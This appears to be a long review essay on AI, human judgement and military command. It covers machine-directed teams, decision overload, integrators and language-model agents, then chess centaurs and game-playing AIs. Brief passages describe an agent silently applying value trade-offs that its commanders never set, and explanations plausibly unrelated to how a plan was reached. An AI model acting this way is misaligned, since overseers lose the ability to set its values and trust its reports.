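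An older dispute shows why it is hard to specify in advance what a system should do, even when its goal is simple. In the 1980s the Reagan administration's Strategic Defense Initiative aimed to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. Lindsay recounts how the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the panel advising on its software. Parnas argued that designers had to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of battle. Military software usually became reliable because people repaired it in the field. The armed services flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and crews in Vietnam kept debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Parnas was writing about hand-written programs, but the designers of a system that learns from data must also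 foresee roughly what the enemy will do.

Goldfarb and Lindsay add that a capable enemy will attack judgement directly. If software makes targeting efficient, the enemy can move to places where any strike would be morally or politically damaging to the attacker. It can also spread disinformation or try to split an alliance over the war's aims. They therefore expect wars fought with AI to be longer and less decisive, whereas many other writers expect them to be faster.

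Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, extends the point to decisions about whether to fight at all. Political scientists often treat war as failed bargaining, in which each side weighs uncertain estimates of its strength, likely losses and possible gains. A state can't maximise its influence and minimise its risk of war at the same time, and the model gives no basis for preferring one to the other. AI can make the choice harder. A state that sends robots risks little, so its enemy may wonder whether it uses them because they work or because it can't bear casualties. An enemy that suspects the latter may attack civilians instead, and a prediction of how many robots will survive a battle wouldn't account for this. Lindsay cites evidence that militants subjected to drone attacks tended to attack civilians more often.

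### Minotaurs

Many armed forces hope for centaurs, human-machine teams in which the human directs the machine. The American analyst Paul Scharre brought this idea from chess into military debate. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) instead expect minotaurs, teams in which the machine directs the humans. The name comes from the mythical creature with a bull's head on a man's body.

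Their argument rests on a difference between software and robots. Computers can already rank targets and choose routes, but robots still struggle with mud, stairs and loading shells. When an army can automate only part of a task, it will often automate the thinking and leave the physical work to people. Amazon's warehouses already work this way. Software stores goods where they are quickest to collect, so workers can't find anything without a device that tells them where to go. Haulage firms increasingly use software to choose lorry drivers' routes and monitor their driving. On a battlefield, gunners might carry and load the shells while a computer chooses the targets and aims.

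Sparrow and Henschke think infantry could follow. The US Army planned a headset that would show soldiers tactical data, and in 2022 it asked companies about adding AI for detecting targets and an "AI-enabled digital battlefield assistant". The assistant would only give advice, but it may combine reports from drones and satellites that a soldier can't see, and a soldier who overrules it may endanger the rest of the squad. People also tend to over-trust reliable machines. Sparrow and Henschke therefore expect soldiers to come to feel bound by the advice, and think regulations may later require them to follow it. They suspect that some supposed centaurs are already minotaurs, such as the Phalanx and the army's counter-rocket system, which are rapid-firing guns with automatic aiming whose operators seldom have grounds to contradict them.

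Amazon's warehouse is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Amazon designed the building, owns the data and knows exactly what it wants. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect machines to do best under these conditions. The minotaurs there are good evidence about military warehouses, but much weaker evidence about a squad in a city where the enemy has cut the radio link.

Sparrow and Henschke disagree most clearly with Goldfarb and Lindsay about targeting. Sparrow and Henschke argue that the setting often makes the decision easy, since every enemy tank or submarine in an area may be a lawful target and software can tell these from civilian objects. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat targeting with poor data as their standard example of risky automation. Both could be right about different places, since a submarine in a closed military zone is fairly easy to classify, but a pickup truck in a town may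 belong to a militia or a civilian.

Sparrow and Henschke also think the ethical case for minotaurs is strong. If machine direction prevents friendly fire and wins battles sooner, a commander who refuses it may be exposing troops to needless danger. They consider the objections that a machine that sends soldiers to their deaths treats them only as means, which Kant forbids, and subjects them to arbitrary power, which republican political theory opposes. But human generals also send soldiers to die for larger purposes, and soldiers accept this when they enlist. Sparrow and Henschke still suspect that machine command is wrong because it seems to rank machines above people. They add that anyone who rejects it for this reason will have trouble explaining why machines may kill people.

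Minotaurs would not refute the economic theory in its narrow form, because judgement can become more valuable without more soldiers getting to use it. Sparrow and Henschke concede that their contrast between minotaurs and centaurs is overdrawn, and that a team can look like either depending on where one draws its boundary. They also presume that civilian leaders would set an army's war aims even if an AI commanded it. People would then still supply the payoffs, but only a few people at the top. This is the concentration of authority that Goldfarb and Lindsay said would follow from specifying judgement in advance. Minotaurs would, however, contradict their further prediction that judgement will spread through the ranks.

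### Decisions at machine speed

Hill and Gerras, of the US Army War College, doubt that people can exercise judgement as fast as AI would require. *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* compares a future commander to the heroine of an American television comedy who wraps chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, she hides chocolates in her mouth and hat. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and has the belt sped up again.

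They expect sensors and uncrewed weapons to produce more decisions than people can make. Suppose software sends an officer sixty strike proposals an hour, and each needs two minutes of consideration. The officer can consider only thirty an hour, so after three hours ninety are waiting. By then the oldest proposals are out of date, and other units may have planned around them. Soldiers don't readily give up, and everyone who could help is also busy, so the officer improvises.

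The officer might improvise by bundling proposals into batches of ten, which clears the queue but allows only twelve seconds per strike if each batch gets two minutes. The officer might instead defer to the system, accepting each recommendation without the required checks. Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender, a system Israel reportedly used to select targets in Gaza, who described working in much this way. The officer might also alter the system without permission, by marking decisions as less urgent, shortening the information displayed or letting the software handle more cases alone.

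This last improvisation is a judgement in the narrow sense. Suppose the battery's software fires without human approval above a probability of 0.99, and a tired operator lowers the setting to 0.90. The system now treats a wrongful shot as nine times as bad as a missed bomber, instead of ninety-nine times. Nobody discussed the change, and headquarters may not know about it. Hill and Gerras also worry about how such changes combine, because in a closely connected system an adjustment that eases the work at one desk can cause a failure elsewhere.

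Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems with the power to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. Their argument for the bottleneck is convincing, but the conclusion depends on what sets the pace of decisions. For an air-defence battery, incoming missiles set it. A force that is bombing a list of targets largely sets its own pace, and it could send the officer thirty proposals an hour instead of sixty. Some targets would escape as a result, but a commander can weigh that loss. They support their forecast about high-intensity war with testimony and psychology, but they don't measure how performance changes as the pace rises.

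Their objection is about the supply of judgement, not its value. Scarce things are often valuable, and an army that is short of judgement has a reason to use less of it by setting payoffs in advance, as Devitt proposed, but that brings back the problem Parnas identified.

### Plans that nobody can follow

Slow decisions raise a different difficulty. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) expect advanced AI to propose plans that look as reckless to generals as General Ulysses Grant's Vicksburg plan looked to his subordinate William Sherman in the American Civil War. In 1863 Grant proposed to march behind the Confederate city without a secure supply line. Sherman expected a disaster but obeyed, and the plan succeeded.

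Hill and Blair describe an "AI-command dilemma", in which a commander must either carry out a plan that nobody on the staff can follow or reject it and perhaps lose to an enemy who trusted his AI. Asking the software for an explanation doesn't solve the problem, because it can produce a plausible account that has little to do with how it reached the plan, and a staff at war has no time to check. Hill and Blair also argue that the most original plans will be the hardest to understand. Their main evidence that machines can be original comes from games such as Go, where players soon see whether an unusual move worked.

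The proposed remedy borrows from field artillery, where independent calculations must agree before a gun fires. Several AI systems, built separately, would analyse the same problem. A plan they agreed on would go to the commander, who would have some reason to trust it, and any disagreement would call for human scrutiny.

Cross-checking would catch some faults, such as a corrupted data feed that only one system uses. It helps less with the dilemma, because if a brilliant plan is one that most planners would miss, cross-checking may reject it and pass the conventional plan. Systems trained on similar material may also share an error and so confirm it. Artillery crews can check their calculations against well-understood physics and see where a shell lands, but a campaign happens only once.

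Agreement between machines also doesn't show that the payoffs are right. Three systems might all recommend the quickest route through a city because their designers gave the residents' lives the same low weight. Without understanding every step, the commander can ask what the plan puts at risk, what happens if it fails and whether the objective is worth that. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, what Hill and Blair call the AI's strategic judgement is mostly a prediction that a plan will work, and the commander can still reject the plan if it would do too much harm.

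That reply is only partly convincing, because the estimate of the plan's risks comes from the same software. If the software estimates an 80% chance of success, the commander must decide whether to believe it. Sherman could judge Grant by his record and argue with him. A commander would need a comparable record for the AI, from conditions close to those of the present war, and such a record is hard to build before the war starts.

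### Who configures the system

Commanders rarely set the payoffs in software themselves. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) draws attention to integrators, the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. Integrators explain the users' needs to developers and the system's limits to users. They often go unnoticed when they do the job well, and after a failure people tend to blame the design or the user.

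Müller and colleagues write about decisions to go to war, where an integrator has little feedback or training data. They contrast AI systems used for these decisions with ciphers. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that the Japanese codeword "AF" meant Midway Island. They had a false message sent about a water shortage there, and the Japanese repeated the news using "AF". Japan's cipher had failed in a way that someone could detect and correct. But if software classifies an enemy's troop movements as preparation for an invasion and a government strikes first, nobody will ever learn for certain whether the invasion was coming. There is also little data to train on, because each decision to go to war tends to involve a new enemy and such decisions are far rarer than decisions to use force within a war.

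With so little feedback, the settings that integrators choose may stay in place for years. Someone decided that the battery's display would show six objects out of forty, and that a partial match to a civilian flight plan would fall below the cut-off. A low cut-off would clutter the screen and a high one could hide an airliner, so whoever set it was weighing *F* against *M*, even if they thought of it as interface design. Users may encourage integrators to settle such choices in advance. In American trials of planning software in 2003, users kept asking for one simple way to enter their statements and avoided the tool's more flexible options.

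Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory allows for this shift. According to the Georgia Tech release, military hierarchies could change depending on who designs and cleans the data systems. But the person whose judgement becomes more valuable may then be a contractor who has never held a command. *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), an opinion piece in Jacobin, argues more harshly that companies sell combat judgement as software while armies keep enough formal human control to deflect blame. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a related criticism, that data-driven targeting has efficiency built in as its overriding aim. On that view, the system already contains a judgement about what to value before any commander uses it.

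Müller and colleagues think integrators' power has limits. Ministers and generals can overrule integrators and may dismiss those who are outside consultants, which can make them afraid to report faults. A system for a head of government also has too few users for the usual method of testing two versions on large groups. Müller and colleagues recommend compulsory training for integrators, direct discussions between them and users, and written standards for their responsibilities. Their argument is conceptual and draws on historical cases, so it identifies where judgement can move but doesn't measure how much has moved there. An armed force could find out by asking who set each threshold in a system and who approved it.

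### Language-model agents and the source of authority

The best-known system that Goldfarb and Lindsay cited in 2020, Project Maven, helped analysts process drone footage. Such software may report that an object is probably a truck, but someone else has to judge the value of hitting it. A language-model agent in 2026 can do more. If told to protect a town, it can propose and rank objectives, draft several courses of action, and recommend one with reasons. Those reasons may include a trade-off, such as accepting more risk to the airfield to spare an airliner.

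The agent is still technically predicting, since it produces text likely to follow from its instructions and training. But it can predict what a commander would want and then act on that prediction. If the officer never states *F* and *M*, the agent will choose values based on doctrine, earlier orders and whatever its training has made it favour. Suppose it treats a wrongful shot as nine times as bad as a missed bomber, and the defence minister would have said ninety-nine. At a probability of 0.95 the agent recommends firing, though the minister's ratio would require a probability above 0.99. The officer sees a recommendation with sensible reasons and may never see the ratio the agent used.

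An article from CSIS, a Washington research institute, predicted that the line between machine prediction and human judgement would blur as forces came to depend on AI. More precisely, the aircraft example suggests that estimating a probability and valuing an outcome are still separate tasks, but that a machine can do both. A reviewer can still ask which task went wrong. The values an agent applies ultimately come from people, but these may be a developer's staff or the writers of its training text, who are outside the chain of command.

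Agents might also improve human judgement. The philosopher Karina Vold explores how AI could support commanders' reasoning about the use of force, and considers the risks. An agent could ask the officer how the airliner's home country would respond, or point out that two orders imply different values for *F*. The officer's choice would then be better informed, provided the officer has time to answer. But if agents usually supply the answer as well, officers will get less practice at judging, and an army could lose a skill that will become more valuable if the theory is right.

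Defenders of the theory can reply that authority and responsibility must still come from a human. Lindsay writes that deciding what is worth killing and dying for is a judgement AI cannot make. This is much stronger as a claim about authority than as one about output, where it is wrong because an AI agent will readily produce an answer. A ratio of ninety-nine to one becomes a state's policy only when someone entitled to speak for the state adopts it, just as a staff officer's draft becomes an order when the commander signs it. That person can explain the choice to a parliament or a court, and can be dismissed or imprisoned for it. Even Sparrow and Henschke, who expect machines to direct soldiers, think the law will assign responsibility to a human further up the chain of command.

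This reply establishes less than Goldfarb and Lindsay claimed, because it shows only that a human must authorise the values. Someone could do that by signing a document prepared entirely by software. The reply doesn't show that the human will weigh anything, or that armies will need more people with good judgement. A writer for The Cove, an Australian Army website, asked in 2026 what standard a commander should meet when AI has written the recommendation and the whole decision takes less than 90 seconds. Published Australian doctrine did not yet include such a standard. Without one, investigators have no agreed way to tell whether a commander set the ratio between *F* and *M* or approved one that the software supplied.

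## What human and computer chess teams showed

The rules of chess fix the value of each outcome at one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss, so a person who helps a chess computer contributes very little judgement in the narrow sense. The person can still add discernment, which here means a better idea of which move will work. Chess is therefore a fairly clean test of whether people can improve a machine's predictions, and military writers have relied on it heavily. Their favourite sentence is by Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, who wrote it about a single tournament.

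### From Deep Blue to freestyle chess

Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he played thirty-two chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and beat them all. In 1996 he narrowly beat Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer. IBM then doubled the computer's processing power, and he lost the rematch in 1997. Deep Blue evaluated about 200 million possible moves a second, but Kasparov thought it about as intelligent as a programmable alarm clock. By 2010 a $50 program on a home computer could easily beat most grandmasters, the players with the game's highest title.

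After the defeat, Kasparov proposed that people and computers play as partners, a format he called advanced chess. He first tried it in León, Spain, in June 1998, against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running Fritz 5, a chess engine (a program that evaluates positions and proposes moves). In two of the six games, they could also consult a database of past games. The match ended 3–3. Because both players had the same help, the result couldn't show whether a team beats a computer alone.

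Freestyle chess allowed that comparison, because entrants could use any mix of people and machines. Playchess.com held a large freestyle tournament in 2005. Two Hydra machines, which ran on special chess hardware with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Several grandmasters entered with strong computers, but the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers. Some of their opponents were rated 1,000 points higher, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), and many people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them.

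Kasparov concluded from this in his 2010 essay that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it more remarkable that this combination was also "superior to a strong human + machine + inferior process". Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reproduces the passage.

This is an accurate report of what happened in 2005, but it is weak evidence for a general law. The amateurs won the final 2.5–1.5 against Vladimir Dobrov, a grandmaster working with a colleague rated above 2600. Three of the four games were draws, so one win decided the match. The teams also differed in their engines, hardware and preparation, and nobody measured the effect of process separately.

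Later events support the first half of Kasparov's claim better than the second. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs consistently took first place in the eight main freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who directed a later tournament, is more guarded in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), where he says that those results favoured the centaurs but that machines playing alone had a few spectacular successes. He also recalls, without giving figures, that grandmasters who knew little about computers did not do especially well in those years, which gives some support to the second half of the claim.

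### What the humans contributed

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually began with three or fewer candidate moves, drawn from their own experience or from a consensus among the engines. Each then explored different lines. When one found something promising, they examined it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They knew which kinds of position each engine tended to evaluate wrongly. They also worked around the horizon effect, in which an engine misses a consequence just beyond its search depth.

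Preparation mattered at least as much. Stephen had played hundreds of practice games with the opening the pair used in their one win in the final. Their sixteenth move came from a correspondence game he had found months before, and by then they had gained two minutes on the clock while Dobrov was using up his time. On move 23 nearly every engine preferred a quiet pawn move, but the pair moved their queen because this forced Dobrov to misplace his own queen before he could advance in the centre. The label "weak" therefore fits these players only when they played without a computer.

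The method also had drawbacks. In an earlier match the pair had an opponent in trouble, but they argued about the next move, missed the best one and let the opponent equalise. Nickel lists similar problems. People take time to operate the software and make mistakes doing so, whereas an engine on its own calculates without interruption, even while its opponent is thinking.

A game from 2014 illustrates the value of human direction and how easily a human can fail to provide it. Erdogan Günes had a winning attack, but his engines rated the key move as a draw, and he trusted them and settled for an even endgame. His opponent, who was also watching an engine, had noticed the danger. In Nickel's tests afterwards, Houdini 4 took 80 minutes to rank the winning move first, and Stockfish took three minutes. Stockfish found the win in about half a minute if someone entered the next few obvious moves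 by hand. Günes had spent three and a half minutes on the move.

### How the advantage shrank

Jesper Juul's *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess* (2010) quotes Kasparov's view that contests between an unaided champion and a machine were interesting only from about 1994 to 2004, because computers went so quickly from too weak to too strong. Human and computer teams kept an advantage for some years after that. The best figures on how long that advantage lasted come from the 2014 tournament, in which thirty players could choose before each round to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone.

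After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against unassisted engines and led 53.5–42.5. The breakdown by colour, calculated from Nickel's figures, is more informative than the total.

| Centaurs playing | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

White moves first and so normally has a small advantage in the opening. Nickel concluded that centaurs gained mainly by exploiting that advantage, and that their superiority almost vanished when they didn't get an opening advantage. They also played White more often. If they had played each colour equally often, they would have scored about 54%.

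That is a small edge and could be luck. A fair coin tossed 37 times splits at least as unevenly as the 24 wins and 13 losses about one time in ten. The whole edge came against engines other than Cryptic, a private engine that two participants from Abu Dhabi ran on very powerful computers. Cryptic's 30 games against centaurs produced four wins for each side and 22 draws.

In 2017 an engine won another large freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because by then so many games ended in draws that a slip of the mouse or a lost connection could decide the places. Kasparov said the same year that a centaur with a suitable operator could still outperform the best machine. But he had come to describe a more modest role for the human. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024),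 his 2017 book described humans moving from strategy towards "quality control" as engines improved.

Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulated teams to study what happens as the gap in strength widens. Each team paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, an engine that learned only by playing against itself. When they proposed different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish.

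When the two partners were nearly equal in strength, Maia alone scored 40% and Leela alone 35%. A strong chess engine acting as manager raised the team's score to at most 50%, although that engine would have scored 94% alone. A different manager reached 54%. It was never shown the proposed moves but had learned from results which partner to rely on in which positions. Knowledge of the partners helped the team more than the manager's chess skill did, which is close to what Cramton and Stephen claimed about their own success.

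Shoresh and Loewenstein then made Leela stronger and left Maia unchanged. The gain from combining them shrank, and at the two widest gaps in strength neither manager beat Leela alone. An "oracle" that could simulate the opponent's replies in advance still produced gains, so some of Maia's moves were still better than Leela's, but no manager usable in a real game could identify them. A human team might keep its edge for longer than this one did, because Maia chose its moves without calculating ahead, and humans in real centaurs direct an engine's search as well as choosing between proposals.

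### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days for each move, and their international federation allows them to use engines. If people needed only more time to improve on an engine's moves, the improvement should appear in correspondence games.

*USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) gives the full results of the 32nd world correspondence chess final, which ran from 2020 to 2022. The seventeen finalists played 136 games, and 119 were draws. One man lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Excluding his games, 116 of 120 were draws, according to the forum post *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Edwards tied with three others on nine points out of sixteen and took the title by a quarter of a point on the tie-break. He won two games, one of them because of a clerical error, as he admits in a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards,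 2023).

He writes there that strong events now regularly end without a single win. In a forum discussion of the next world final, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, one contributor counted 55 draws by November 2023, and another expected a win only if a player miscopied the engine's move. The federation has looked for ways to separate the players. One system, which readers were debating in 2025 below ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same*, gives extra credit to a player who is ahead on material in a drawn game.

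Edwards still believes that humans direct the engines. His best example is a game from 2017, in which engines rejected his twelfth move for days because it appeared to lose a piece. He liked the move because he had written a book about the bishop sacrifice that justifies it. When he entered the moves leading up to the sacrifice, the engines confirmed that he was winning. But in his second article, he places that game before the arrival of neural-network engines and says that everything has changed since. His remaining hope is slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked. He tried this in the world final, where one small step of his plan took 37 moves. The next step would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. He changed course, but the game still ended in a draw.

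Some of his evidence also suggests that hardware was important. He blames the poor recent results of Russian players mainly on sanctions, which cut them off from high-performance computers. If the human partner were decisive, losing those computers should have hurt them less.

The draws don't prove that the humans contribute nothing. According to The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that experts agreed a game should end in a draw if both sides played properly. If he was right, neither a better human nor a better computer can raise the score by much once every player has a nearly perfect engine. Edwards challenges anyone who thinks a laptop running Stockfish could draw with the top players to prove it. That would be a useful experiment, because if an unaided engine finished level with the finalists, it would show that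 their extra work had not measurably improved their results.

### The analogy in military writing

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College summarise Paul Scharre's case for military centaurs. Scharre argues that the best systems will combine human and machine intelligence and use the advantages of each, as chess teams did when they outplayed both people and computers. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) notes that Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, promoted centaur weapons under human control. The freestyle chess tournaments of 2005 to 2008 support Scharre's analogy, but the support was already weak by 2014, and the later results do not suggest that a team will always beat the machine alone.

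In the War on the Rocks article *Weak Human, Strong Force*, Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues (2022) turn Kasparov's sentence into "Kasparov's Law". They conclude that operators must understand how their software works and where it fails, and that the armed forces should test recruits for data skills and machine logic. Kasparov endorsed the article with the word "Bingo". The chess evidence supports their view that familiarity with the machine matters, both in the winners' account from 2005 and in the simulated teams. It gives much less clear support to their claim that the force with the most computing power will not win future conflicts. Cryptic's results and the Russian players' troubles suggest that computing power can matter a great deal once everybody knows how to use the software.

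Their own advice is also hard to reconcile with a law. For fast tactical systems that have proved reliable, they think operators need less familiarity and more trust. They describe F-16 pilots who switched off an automatic system for avoiding crashes into the ground because early versions took control unnecessarily. Once the system improved, the pilots' distrust became the problem. Human intervention lost its value as the machine got better, as also seems to have happened in chess.

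Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox propose a "strategic centaur". They expect machines to direct people in much tactical and operational work, where speed is decisive, and want senior leaders to keep control of strategy. They support the first part with the claim that a human adds no value in chess when there are only thirty to sixty seconds for each move. The freestyle record is consistent with this. Nickel found that centaurs did better in all-play-all events, where they could prepare for known opponents, than in tournaments that paired players at short notice. Chess does not support the second part. World correspondence finalists had fifty days for every ten moves and still drew almost all their games, so time to think does not by itself enable a person to add value. The better argument for human control of strategy is that somebody must decide what a war is for, a decision that has no equivalent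 in chess.

In a later article for the Modern War Institute, Barry and Wilcox extend the idea into a "neocentaur" for all three levels of war. They warn of "minotaur drift", in which tired or hurried staffs gradually let the software take over decisions they were supposed to check. They cite no chess evidence, but Günes's missed win would have been a useful example, because he accepted his engines' evaluation even though he had the authority to overrule them and enough time to look further.

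They also argue that generative AI will tend to suppress novel ideas. Chess engines differ too much from language models to settle this, but they show that a machine can produce a good new idea. During the 2018 world championship match, the self-taught program AlphaZero suggested an improvement on one of Magnus Carlsen's moves, and Edwards adopted it after testing it at length.

### Good process or a temporary gap

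Some people conclude from this history that a good process beats raw strength, so an army should invest in operators and methods. Others think teams did well only while engines had weaknesses that a person could see, and lost their advantage once those weaknesses were gone.

The second reading explains more of the record, including the small edge in 2014, the even score against the strongest hardware and the simulated teams that stopped gaining as one partner pulled ahead. If the process reading were right, better-trained operators should have been able to keep up with better engines, but correspondence players, who are about as well trained as anyone could be, don't seem to have managed it. Process did matter in 2005, because teams had to know that Shredder and Fritz went wrong in different positions, and the grandmasters mostly didn't know this. Kasparov was comparing teams that had access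 to similar engines at one moment, so his sentence can be true of that moment without being true of later machines.

Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect, because the old engines still run. Researchers could recruit strong and weak players, train half of each group in the freestyle method, and give everyone the same engine and hardware. They could then repeat the matches with engines from 2005, 2014 and today, starting from uneven positions so that fewer games ended in draws. If trained amateurs using today's engine still outscored both untrained grandmasters using it and the engine playing alone, the explanation that credits the teams' process would be right. If every team's advantage over the engine disappeared with the newer software, regardless of training, the advantage was temporary.

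Researchers most often leave out the part of this design in which the engine plays alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, reviewed 84 sets of chess studies published since 2023 and found relatively little on collaboration between people and AI. They point out that a study can show people playing better with a computer's help without showing that the pair plays better than the computer alone. Similarly, if a trial shows that officers choose better targets with software than without it, it also has to score the software by itself to establish whether the officers add anything, and repeat that test after each major upgrade.

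## Why lessons from games may not carry over to war

Chess leaves out much of war. Both players see the whole board, neither can lie about where a piece is, they take turns, and they have nothing to negotiate. Perhaps engines stopped needing human partners only because chess is so simple in these ways. But programs have also played some of the best people in the world at other games that have the features chess lacks.

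### Hidden information and bluffing

In an imperfect-information game, players cannot see everything that matters. Poker is the best-known example, and it rewards deception as well. People tend to think of bluffing as a matter of nerve, but much of it is arithmetic. Suppose the pot holds $100 and on the last round a player bets another $100, holding either an unbeatable hand or nothing. The opponent must pay $100 to call and gains $200 if the bet is a bluff. If a share *q* of such bets are bluffs, calling gains on average

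200*q* − 100(1 − *q*),

which is zero when *q* is one third. Against a player who bluffs exactly that often, the opponent does equally well by always calling, always folding or guessing. The opponent can know the bluffing rate and still have no use for it.

Game theorists call a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and neither side has a built-in advantage, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A program that finds such a strategy doesn't need to read faces or detect lies.

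That guarantee disappears with more than two players, so Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, set the practical goal of beating professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Their program, Pluribus, began by playing at random against copies of itself. After each practice hand, it calculated how much more it would have won with other actions, then chose the better ones more often. This training took eight days on one 64-core server, cost about $144, and produced a rough strategy for the whole game. During real hands, Pluribus refined this strategy by searching ahead, allowing for opponents who might switch between four styles of play. Before acting, it also calculated what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets wouldn't give away its real hand.

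Thirteen professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker took turns playing the AI Pluribus, five at a time, over 10,000 hands. Pluribus won nearly five big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hundred hands, a very high rate against such players. The margin is uncertain, with a standard error about half its size, but luck alone would produce a result this good only about 3% of the time. Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents' play, although they had twelve days to study its habits.

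Poker has fairly little hidden information, because an opponent can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards. Stratego, a board game that resembles chess with concealed pieces, has far more. Each player secretly arranges forty pieces of various ranks in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. A player learns an enemy piece's rank only when it fights one of their own, so a weak piece can advance as though it were strong. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the top three on a large online Stratego site in 2022, but the best humans remained better.

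*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which overtook them and cost a few thousand dollars to train. One part of Ataraxos learned to choose moves and predict results by playing against itself. Another part learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces by training on those games, where the identities of the pieces were known. Before each move, Ataraxos guesses several plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, plays out its candidate moves against each, and becomes more likely to choose the moves that turn out best.

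Over three weeks, the Stratego program Ataraxos played twenty games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player ever. It won fifteen, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him and had time between games to look for weaknesses. One opponent is a small sample, but Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people who attended the 2025 world championship.

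### Speed and a partial view

Players of Stratego and poker can stop to think. In the video game StarCraft II, two players build bases and command hundreds of units at the same time, and each sees only what their own units see. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind tested in 2019 on the game's public ranking system.

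AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games. It then trained for 44 days in a league of programs, some of which were there only to find weaknesses in the main players. A version trained without the human games scored 149 on an internal scale, compared with 1,540 for the full version. DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act, so its advantage did not come simply from faster clicking. It played under anonymous accounts and ranked above 99.8% of rated players.

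AlphaStar played below the level of the very best players. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that its anonymous matches did not measure how well an opponent could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. Brown and Sandholm had already noted that people learned with experience to beat an earlier version of AlphaStar and a program for Dota 2. They suggested that the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium strategy and so left weaknesses for people to find.

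A newer result covers part of this gap. In Generals.io, each player expands an army across a grid and tries to capture the enemy's general. Players see only their own territory and the squares next to it, both sides move every half second, and a feint on one flank can cover an attack on the other. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, with no human games and no reward except for winning or losing. The agent topped the public rankings in each of the ten weeks it was deployed.

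The agent also won 189 of 256 games against the player whom the community considers the best ever, and 32 of 50 against another top player. Its settings stayed the same throughout, so neither opponent had to adapt to a changing agent. Straka and colleagues don't report whether the two players improved as they played, but the players had many more chances to find a weakness than AlphaStar's opponents did.

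The agent seems to have learned to estimate where the hidden general was. After the armies had met but before the general was visible, one internal component gave most weight to the correct block of the map on 32% of turns, and to that block or a neighbouring one on 79%. Random guessing would have been right about 2% and 12% of the time. Straka and colleagues caution that this does not prove the agent used the component to choose its moves. Even so, an officer would call this kind of inference about an unseen enemy part of good judgement in the broad sense.

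### Negotiation and betrayal

Players have no allies in poker, Stratego and StarCraft matches. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, negotiate in private before each turn, and then issue their orders simultaneously. A player usually needs help to advance, but promises are not binding, and the player may gain by attacking whoever helped.

Training a program by having it play against copies of itself works less well when it needs human allies. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that a program trained this way was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly in games with several human players, even when nobody could talk. Copies of a program can cooperate perfectly using conventions that no person shares, and this one had learned habits that did not match what potential human allies expected.

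Cicero, a 2022 program that plays the board game Diplomacy, relied on records of more than 125,000 human games, about 40,000 of which included conversations. A planning component, penalised in training for straying too far from human behaviour, predicted what each player would do and chose Cicero's moves. A language model then wrote messages to match the plan, and filters removed those that were nonsensical or unwise. Experts who checked the model's unfiltered messages in 126 situations found that 93% fitted the plan, but rated only 37% as particularly good.

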